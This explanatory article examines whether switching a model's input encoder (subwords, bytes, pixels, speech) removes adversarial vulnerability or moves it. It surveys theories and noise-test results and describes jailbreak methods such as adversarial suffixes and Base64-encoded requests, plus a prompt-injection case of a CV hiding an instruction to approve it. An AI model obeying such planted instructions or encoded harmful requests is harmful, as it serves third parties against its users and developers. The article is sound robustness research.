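# Does changing a model's input representation remove adversarial vulnerability or move it?

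## How text, images and sound enter a model, and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to its input that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to some original input, by a stated measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Researchers first studied such inputs mostly in classifiers. Large language models have the same weakness, and people now use them to process documents, photographs and speech, and to act on the contents.

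A neural network takes in vectors, which are lists of numbers. An encoder makes these vectors from raw input such as text or sound, and the form in which the input reaches the trainable network is called the input representation. Engineers can choose among several encoders for each kind of input, and the choice affects which changes to the input the network can detect. For example, swapping a letter can change one representation a lot and another only slightly. A better representation might therefore remove some vulnerabilities, but an attacker may find others to exploit.

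### Text as subwords

Most language models read text in pieces somewhat shorter than words. These pieces usually come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words missing from its training data. Training starts from single characters, plus a mark (written "·" here) at the end of each word. The algorithm counts every adjacent pair of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats this for a preset number of merges. In the paper's toy example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" produce four merges: r and · become "r·", l and o become "lo", lo and w become "low", and e and r· become "er·". Together with the ten letters and the end mark, these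 give a vocabulary of fifteen entries.

To read new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower", which is not in the toy dictionary, becomes "low" and "er·". Each piece has a number, which the network uses to look up a learned vector. The network does not receive the letters themselves.

The merges run in a fixed order, so every string has exactly one output, called its canonical tokenization. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) sets this out formally. The vocabulary also allows other tokenizations of the same string. The fifteen entries in the toy vocabulary can spell "lower·" in nine ways, from six single-symbol tokens to the two tokens of the canonical version, and all nine decode to the same word. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) treats a tokenizer as a pair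 of maps, one from text to tokens and one from tokens to text. It traces the ambiguity to the second map, which sends many token sequences to one text.

In the original scheme, a character outside the training alphabet had no token. Byte-level BPE, which arrived with GPT-2, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can encode any string. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) classes the tokenizers of Llama 3 and several other production models as byte-level BPE. Scripts that were rare in the tokenizer's training text need more tokens. A letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes up three bytes, and without merges to combine them it becomes three tokens.

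### Characters, bytes and patches

A character-level model skips the merges and reads one character at a time. A byte-level model reads the bytes that store the text, which are numbers from 0 to 255, normally under the UTF-8 standard. Byte-level and subword tokenization differ by degree. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, built 81 nested BPE tokenizers with between 256 and about a million entries, and the smallest has no merges because the 256 byte values fill its vocabulary.

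A plain byte model has to compute more than four times as many steps as one that reads Llama 3's tokens, which average 4.4 bytes (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024, *Byte Latent Transformer*). Many recent designs therefore group neighbouring bytes into patches inside the network. A small encoder turns bytes into vectors, a patching step pools each group into one vector, and the large main network runs once per patch. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of placing the boundaries, including fixed patching, which cuts after a set number of bytes; whitespace patching, which cuts after spaces and similar bytes; and H-Net, in which a learned router scores each position.

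The fourth way is entropy patching, which Pagnoni and colleagues use. They first train a small byte-level language model whose only job is to predict the next byte. At each position i they compute the entropy of its prediction,

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) log p(xᵢ = v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁),

where v runs over the possible bytes. The entropy is high when the small model is unsure what comes next. One rule opens a new patch wherever H exceeds a set threshold; another opens one wherever H jumps by more than a set amount over the previous byte. In their example "George R.R. Martin", the entropy crosses the threshold at "G" and again at the first "e", so "G" forms a patch by itself and the second patch runs to the end of the name.

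Editing one byte can change how the model represents the text after it. The small model's predictions depend on all the earlier text, so a typo can move later patch boundaries. Pagnoni and colleagues also add information to each byte's vector about the runs of three to eight bytes that end there, so changing one byte alters its own vector and the next seven.

### Pictures and sound

Text can also enter a model as an image. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a model with no vocabulary. A renderer draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high, the model cuts the strip into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear map turns the 768 colour values of each square into a vector. The squares do not line up with letters or words. Rust and colleagues found that, without further training, PIXEL can struggle with text drawn differently from the text it saw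 in pretraining, so the font is in effect part of the encoder.

Photographs and screenshots go through an encoder that is itself a trained network. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, computes a vector for each, averages these down to 256 and projects them into the language model. The vectors are continuous, so a slightly different pixel gives a slightly different vector. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), an overview of visual coding, reports that nearly all modern multimodal models use encoders of this type. Other models use a discrete image tokenizer, which replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the nearest entry in a finite codebook before passing it on (*Decoupling Vision and Language*, 2026). The open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does this, turning each block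 of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes in the same vocabulary as the text tokens.

Speech offers a similar choice, with transcription as an added option. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of system: those that transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, those such as Qwen2-Audio that feed in continuous vectors, and those such as SpeechGPT that turn sound into discrete speech tokens. Transcription discards accent and emotion. Discrete tokens keep more of the sound and continuous vectors keep the most, so sound has more ways to influence the answer in these systems. Aloufi and colleagues point out that the choice also determines whether an attacker works on the waveform or on tokens.

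### One sentence, changed three ways

The toy tokenizer splits the sentence "it is lower" into eight tokens: i, t, ·, i, s, ·, low, er·. A production tokenizer would probably need three, one per word. A byte model receives eleven numbers, 105 116 32 105 115 32 108 111 119 101 114, where 32 is the space. A pixel model receives a short strip of squares with the words drawn across them. Someone could put a typo in the last word, replace its Latin "o" with the Cyrillic "о", or keep the text the same and split the word into different tokens.

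| Last word | Toy subword tokenizer | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | low, er· | 108 111 119 101 114 | five letter shapes |
| loewr (typo) | lo, e, w, r· | 108 111 101 119 114 | two shapes trade places |
| lower with Cyrillic "о" | l, unknown, w, er· | 108 208 190 119 101 114 | same picture, if the font draws both letters alike |
| lower, split differently | lo, w, er· | 108 111 119 101 114 | same picture |

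The misspelled word shares no subword tokens with the original, though the typo hardly slows a reader, and it changes only two of the word's five bytes. The Cyrillic letter blocks the merges that would have built "low". With byte-level BPE, the letter itself would become one token or two, depending on the merges available. It also adds one byte to the sequence, which matters for a model that groups bytes into patches. With fixed patches of four bytes, the original sentence is split into "it i", "s lo" and "wer". After the substitution, the new letter's two bytes fall in different patches. The change in the last row affects the subword model's input but not the byte model's or the pixel model's.

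### Noise, search and the attacker's access

These changes could be accidents. A noise test makes them at random and reports average accuracy, which is the right measure for accidental typos. An attacker looks for the worst case, the single change that does the most damage. Accuracy in that case can be far below the average, so a good noise score is weak evidence about attacks. Suppose that one typo in ten thousand flips a model's answer. A noise test would put the model's accuracy under typos at 99.99%, but someone who tries ten thousand random typos has a 63% chance of hitting a harmful one, and someone with a search method needs fewer tries.

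An attacker's access determines what they can search over, so it helps here to group attackers by what they can submit to the model.

An attacker limited to text types strings and reads the answers. NIST calls this query access and, where the attacker knows little else about the system, a black-box attack. The tokenizer always returns the canonical split, so this attacker cannot produce the last row of the table. An attacker who can submit token numbers, either by running the model or through an interface that accepts them, can choose any of the nine splits. Attacks that do this are called adversarial tokenization. This attacker may also be able to insert control tokens that ordinary text cannot produce.

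An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much and in which direction the output changes when each input number changes slightly. NIST notes that images suit this method because their values vary continuously. In text, the attacker has to replace one symbol with another and can use the gradient only as a guide to which replacements to try. An attacker with the weights can also carry out representation-space attacks, which alter the vectors inside the model directly, whereas data-space attacks change the raw input. A remote attacker normally cannot alter those vectors directly.

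Adversarial inputs made with access to a model's weights are worth studying for two reasons, even though anyone who holds the weights can instead retrain the model to stop refusing, which NIST lists separately. First, white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, show how a defence performs against the strongest attacker. NIST's definition of these attacks includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Second, inputs found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

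Attackers also differ in their aims. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the developer trained the model to refuse. In prompt injection, as the term is used here, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model was only meant to process. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because it also counts some of what users type to override a system's instructions as prompt injection.) *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the model, only control of a document it will read. David C explains that a language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts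 the next token from all of the text together. The injected sentence can be ordinary English, so spelling and tokenization are less obviously relevant than they are to a garbled jailbreak.

### Closed, moved or opened

Let x be the raw input, φ the encoder, and f the trainable network that takes the encoder's output, so the model's output is f(φ(x)). An attack class A is a set of changes that an attacker may make, and A(x) is the set of inputs that those changes can produce from x.

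A new encoder closes A by construction when φ(x′) = φ(x) for every x and every x′ in A(x). The network then receives the same numbers before and after the attack, so no amount of searching helps the attacker. This can be established by inspecting φ, without training or attacking a model. Byte input closes re-splitting this way because all nine splits of "lower·" decode to the same bytes. Rendering closes lookalike substitution only for pairs of letters that the font draws with identical pixels. A discrete image tokenizer comes close to closing very small pixel changes, but does not do so in general, because even a small change can move a vector across the border between two codebook entries.

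Gastaldi and colleagues call a tokenizer exact when decoding its output always returns the original text, and they show that an exact tokenizer never gives two different texts the same encoding. An exact, or lossless, encoder therefore closes no class of text edits. Byte-level BPE without a clean-up step and raw bytes are both lossless. Moving from the first to the second closes re-splitting, but any further gain against typos or lookalikes has to come from f having learned to respond better, which only experiments can show. An encoder must discard information to close a class of text edits. For example, lowercasing all input closes changes of capitals, but it also leaves the model unable to tell "Polish" from "polish".

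A vulnerability has moved when attack class A stops working, or takes much more effort, and the attacker can reach the same goal through another class, B, with about as much effort as A used to take. Effort can be measured in edits, queries or computing time, and researchers have to state which they use. They also have to test B, because repeating only the old attack against the new encoder cannot show whether the vulnerability has gone or moved.

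A new encoder opens a class of attack when input changes that previously had no effect become useful to an attacker. This can happen when the system starts accepting a new kind of input. If a model renders text itself, the network receives only pictures its renderer can draw, but if the model accepts uploaded images, an attacker can set every pixel. It can also happen when the new encoder keeps a distinction that the old one erased, as when raw bytes replace a tokenizer that lowercased everything. Less obviously, the way an encoder represents control markers can open a class of attack. The tokenizer of *Back to Bytes* (2025) represents its special markers with control bytes, which can also appear in a text string, so users could write the markers themselves if an application did not strip those characters from their input. Zheng and colleagues reserve numbers above 255 for their markers,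 and no text can produce those numbers.

### Why a new encoder does not shrink the attacker's choice of texts

Some jailbreaks append a suffix to the request, a string of odd fragments that a search has assembled token by token from the tokenizer's vocabulary. An attacker can send the same suffix as text to a model that reads bytes instead of tokens, because every token stands for some sequence of bytes. If the tokenized model uses byte-level BPE, the two models accept exactly the same texts, because its vocabulary includes every single byte. A pixel model that renders its own input accepts any text its renderer can draw.

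The argument does not establish whether a given suffix still works, since a string that makes one model comply may be meaningless to another. It also does not cover control tokens, which have no spelling. Speech is a partial exception to the argument. A system that transcribes speech first passes on only what its recogniser can write down, and a suffix of stray punctuation may be lost when read aloud.

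The input representation does change the attacker's search. With a suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, swapping one token gives two million candidates for the next step. At 4.4 bytes per token, the same suffix is 88 bytes long, and swapping one byte gives about 22,500 candidates. The byte attacker has far fewer options to test at each step, but a byte swap alters a single character or less, whereas a token swap can replace a whole word. These counts alone don't settle which search is easier. Someone attacking a byte model also isn't limited to one-byte steps, because they can propose changes in any unit, including whole tokens from another model's vocabulary.

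## What theories of adversarial vulnerability predict about changing the representation

Whether a new encoder should help depends on why small changes fool networks, and researchers disagree about that. Four explanations have experimental support: fragile patterns in the training data, the large number of input values, the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions, and safety training that covers fewer kinds of input than the model can read. The last is about jailbreaks. The other three come mostly from work on image classifiers, so applying them to text takes some care.

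### Fragile patterns in the data

A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that helps it guess the label, including patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

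E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change the attacker may make:

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0,

where Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so the classifier has no reason to prefer a robust feature to a fragile one.

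Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a random target class for each image. They then altered each image very slightly, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class, and labelled it as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels. If the alterations had been noise, the classifier should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

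In a harsher version, a fixed rule set the target class, so that all dogs might be labelled "cats". The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on it would fail on normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Gabriel Goh had objected to the random version after finding that a little visible information leaks into the relabelled set and helps the classifier. The fixed rule deals with this objection because visible information can only lower accuracy under it.

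In a contrasting experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked inputs. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images, with only the data changed, produced a classifier with good accuracy under attack.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

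Switching from byte-level BPE to raw bytes loses no information, so the model can still learn every fragile pattern. An encoder could prevent this only by discarding those patterns, and accuracy on ordinary inputs should then fall because the patterns were useful. The choice of encoder may still affect which patterns are easy to learn. For example, the presence of one whole-word token is a highly predictive feature that a single typo destroys. A byte model could instead learn a feature that depends on most of the word's letters and survives the typo, but training on clean text does not reward it for doing so. The vulnerability would then tend to move to other edits.

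### The number of input values

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from a piece of calculus. Let L be the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. For a small change δ to the input, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times δ. An attacker who may shift each pixel by up to ε will choose the direction of every shift to match the sign of the gradient there, so that all the contributions add up:

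largest change in L ≈ ε · (|∂L/∂x₁| + |∂L/∂x₂| + … + |∂L/∂x_d|),

where d is the number of input values.

For a single neuron connected to all d inputs, that sum grows with d. Engineers normally start training with random weights of variance 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output at about the same size however many inputs it has, so a typical weight is about 1/√d. The attack then adds d contributions of about ε/√d each, for a total of about ε√d. Under random noise of the same size, most of the contributions cancel and the output typically moves by only about ε whatever d is, so the gap between the effects of an attack and of random noise widens as the input grows.

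A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. A photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 has 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many. On this argument, damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the same small shift per pixel does seven times as much damage in the larger image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d rule holds at the start of training for a broad class of networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and which most current networks have. It also assumes random weights, so they tested whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, which adds no information, and trained a separate network at each size. Accuracy was the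 same at every size, but after training the gradients still grew with √d, and the networks were easier to fool as image size increased.

With these redundant dimensions, a network could have stayed exactly as hard to fool as before by averaging each block and then applying the small-image classifier. Ordinary training did not produce such a network, but adversarial training came close. It used attacks generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss. As the strength of this training increased, the effect of image size weakened and eventually vanished, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

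Larger inputs can help an adversarially trained network when the extra dimensions hold real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the test with about 80,000 real photographs at 256 × 256 pixels and shrank them instead. Adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

A rival version of the dimension argument attributes vulnerability to the data, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that the argument's premise fails for real images. The argument assumes that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through a high-dimensional space, which would put almost every image close to a boundary between classes, whatever the classifier. Real image classes instead occupy a volume that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With the paper's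 measurements, the best-known theorem of this kind gives a lower bound below zero on the chance of a successful attack, so the bound is uninformative.

Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, on three sets of images at 64 to 400 pixels a side. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that sorted pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at the lowest resolution to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the highest, a factor of nearly six. The √d rule predicts a factor of 39, because the squared change should shrink by the same factor that d grows. Vulnerability therefore increased as the theory predicts, but more slowly, at least for this network, which had already been trained on other images and received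 more real detail at each higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the data's geometry or in the networks.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a classifier assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated how many dimensions the set of such images spans. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real photographs of one class span only 10 to 20. The images confidently classified as cats, for example, fill almost the whole space, so any picture is close to one of them. Among 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, although even the most robust still had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that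 cutting the number of inputs is not enough, and that the set of images confidently assigned to a class has to shrink too.

The attacker may also control only part of the input, as when a model reads a user's text together with a stranger's image. In the one-neuron example, an attacker who controls k of the d inputs moves the output by about εk/√d, which is a fraction k/d of the full effect. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on three image classifiers by letting PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values. With a limit on the shift per value, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the product ε · k/d, so an attacker with half the inputs needed twice the shift. Success fell substantially only when the attacker's share dropped below roughly 10%. The subsets were random, so an attacker who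 could choose which inputs to control might need fewer.

### Features that share directions

The superposition explanation relies on a common assumption in research on the inner workings of neural networks, that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. In n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works well as long as few features are active at once.

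Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, of length one, and is active with strength aᵢ. The internal vector is then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer that reads off feature j gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum on the right is interference. Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an attacker activates each of them at a strength of 0.05, none is strong enough to matter by itself, but together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading of feature j. Ordinary inputs almost never activate features in that combination.

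In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing sparsity, which is how often each feature is absent, because the network packs in more features when each one is rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip at the point where the network arranges features in opposite pairs. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the models they compared, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

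The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a real image network, because nobody can yet set its level of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate internal vectors into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as one would expect if fewer features overlapped.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where the right answer is computable after any change. Each input holds pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. An attack counts only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer does not. They worked out the most effective change for pushing the answer from class j to class k,

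δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions that read out the two classes. The attacks that PGD found pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a linear network that is close to inevitable, so it is weak evidence for superposition in particular. A better test was to give the network as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing had to overlap. A thousand attempts then produced no successful attack.

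Their results on transfer are directly relevant to changing the encoder. When the input features were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks built on one network worked on another. When features were correlated in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. Correlations across all the classes made the networks arrange their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

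Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer before the output in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes were a good predictor of how an attack would affect other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Interference between the output classes is therefore not the whole cause, and Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

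*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops fragile features, and with fewer features to store it needs less overlap. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network and planted 30 strong features, scaled up by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to 0.2, to stand for robust and non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those levels. The set-up makes this result likely, because the attacker has a budget of roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack can swamp any of them. Real fragile features may not be so easy to distinguish from robust ones by size.

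If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a new encoder helps only if it reduces the number of features the network has to store per dimension. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its output directions have to overlap. A byte-level model of the same width has only 256 output values, so its output directions don't have to overlap. But its middle layers still have to represent words, people and places, which far outnumber its dimensions. Attacks would therefore probably still work but use different combinations of features, and old attacks would probably transfer poorly if the new encoder led the network to arrange its features differently.

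### Safety training that covers too little

A jailbreak exploits a different kind of weakness, since it aims to make the model comply with a request it should refuse rather than make an error. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes some jailbreaks to mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

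Their clearest case is Base64, a standard code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They took 32 harmful requests that the developers had used in testing. When the requests were in plain text, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did. When both the request and the answer had to be in Base64, the rates were 34% and 38%. Encoding the request alone had much less effect (9% and 0%), so part of the success came from the unusual form of the answer. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied 3% of the time, but 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it could not read Base64, and this inability protected it from the attack.

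These models and their rates are long out of date, but the comparison shows how a gain in capability can make a new class of attacks possible. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not close the gap between capability and safety, because a larger model can read more forms of input and each form needs safeguards. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Training against known attacks was not enough either. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one of the 28 attacks Wei and colleagues tried succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

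*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this idea by sorting attacks according to which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that safety training did not cover the combination.

On this account, whether a new representation creates a gap depends on the order of training. If a byte-level model receives its safety training in bytes, the encoder by itself creates no new gap. If engineers attach an image or speech encoder to a model that learned refusals only from typed requests, those refusals may not carry over to the new input. For the same reason, a separate filter that reads only typed text would miss a request drawn in a picture.

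A model that gets better at reading misspelled or disguised text has gained a capability, as GPT-4 did when it learned to read Base64. Unless its refusals improve too, more jailbreaks could succeed even as its score on a noise test rises.

Wei and colleagues propose a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. Such a prompt works through the meaning of its words, so there is no obvious reason a change of encoder should affect it.

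### Where the explanations conflict

All four explanations place the cause of adversarial vulnerability outside the encoder. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data combined with training that rewards only accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to how networks scale their weights, though the encoder sets the number of inputs. In the superposition explanation, the cause is compression inside the network, which correlations in the data help to shape. Mismatched generalization is a fault of training. Because the encoder's influence is indirect in every case, there is reason to expect only modest gains from changing it unless the data or the training also changes.

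The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images are hard to explain by fragile patterns in the data alone, because copying pixels made the networks easier to fool without adding any new pattern. The dimension argument explains those results, but it does not explain why a classifier trained only on mislabelled, slightly altered images should do well on normal ones, which fragile patterns can explain.

Ilyas and colleagues and the superposition researchers disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Under the definition above, fragility depends on the feature and the allowed changes, not on the network's inner workings. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the relabelling experiment in line with this view. They suggest that the alterations activate interfering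 combinations of useful circuits, and that a new classifier learns those circuits from the alterations.

Changing the encoder could help settle this. Two lossless encoders give their networks the same information about the same text. If the networks are still fragile in quite different places, the data cannot be the only cause.

### From continuous pixels to discrete text

The √d argument assumes an attacker who can shift every input value slightly and independently. Someone typing text can only swap whole symbols, so wider token vectors give the network more numbers to process without giving this attacker more control. The same is true of the many colour values that a model such as PIXEL reads, because its renderer sets them. The argument applies in full to uploaded images and audio files.

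*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) compares attacks on tokens with attacks that directly set vectors inside a language model, measuring the attacker's control in bits. Attacks on the vectors are much stronger, but most of the difference seems to come from the attacker controlling more bits. Forcing one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of input control in models that differed in size by a factor of about a hundred, and a bit of control had a similar effect whether the attacker used vectors or tokens.

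A suffix of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives an attacker about 330 bits of control. An image of 896 × 896 pixels, the size that Gemma 3 takes, has 2.4 million colour values. If the attacker can only leave each value alone or move it up or down by one step out of 255, the image still gives about 3.8 million bits, more than ten thousand times as many. Nobody has shown that each bit gives as much influence over the model in images as in text, and an encoder that averages patches together will reduce the attacker's control. Still, the size of the difference suggests that accepting images matters far more than the choice between tokens and bytes.

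"Small" also means something different in text than in images. Changing a pixel by one colour step is invisible anywhere in an image, but changing one letter can turn "now" into "not". The definition of a robust feature still works, because Δ(x) can be a set of spelling changes instead of pixel shifts. But researchers then have to check that each change preserves the meaning, because limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee it.

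The superposition explanation should in principle apply to text too, since language models also store more features than they have dimensions. The difficulty for an attacker is finding a real string that activates the right features together. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that such strings are plentiful, and that for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make it likely, but they leave that to future work. Mismatched generalization already applies to text, because Wei and colleagues developed it there.

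### Predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the cause it proposes is the main one. If an explanation makes no prediction about a test, the result is not evidence for or against that explanation.

| Test | Non-robust features | Input dimension | Superposition | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace subwords with bytes and keep the training data | Vulnerability moves to other edits | No prediction for typed text | Attacks continue through other combinations of features | No new gap if safety training also used bytes |
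| Accept uploaded images | Attackers gain the fragile patterns of images | Smaller shifts suffice as the pixel count grows | Attacks exploit overlaps between image features and others | Refusals weaken if safety training used only text |
| Pass images through a finite codebook | Robustness improves only if the codes lose fragile patterns, at a cost in accuracy | Shifts that leave every code unchanged stop working; larger ones may not | Little gain if the network stays as compressed | No gain against a plainly visible request |
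| Send an attack to a model with another encoder | Succeeds if both models learned the same fragile patterns | No prediction | Succeeds if features overlap in similar ways | Succeeds if both models can read the form and neither learned to refuse it |
| Improve the reading of misspelled text | Typos do less harm; untested edits may still work | No prediction | No prediction | Disguised harmful requests succeed more often unless refusals improve too |
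| Train on attacked inputs | Robustness rises and some accuracy is lost | The effect of input size fades | The network stores fewer features, with less interference | Refusals improve mainly for the forms covered |

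## Noise tests: subword, character, byte and pixel models on misspelled text

A model that reads small units could in principle recognise a misspelled word from the letters that are still correct. Pagnoni and colleagues describe this as a very early reason for building byte-level models. Researchers have checked this idea with noise tests, which corrupt text at random or by a fixed rule.

### Character-based translation

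In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three translation systems on misspelled text. Nematus read subwords, char2char read single characters, and charCNN kept whole words as its units but computed each word's vector from its letters. One kind of noise swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last in place. Another replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. Belinkov and Bisk also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, enough to replace about 40% of the words in the German test text. The table gives the German-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

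| System | Reads | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | subwords | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| char2char | characters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| charCNN | words built from characters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

The character-based systems did better on noisy text than the subword system, but all three lost more than half their score on real misspellings and more than 70% on swapped letters. A native German speaker had no trouble with a scrambled paragraph that all three systems failed to translate. The input units don't account for all the differences between the systems, because Belinkov and Bisk used pretrained versions of Nematus and char2char but trained charCNN themselves on talks like those in the test.

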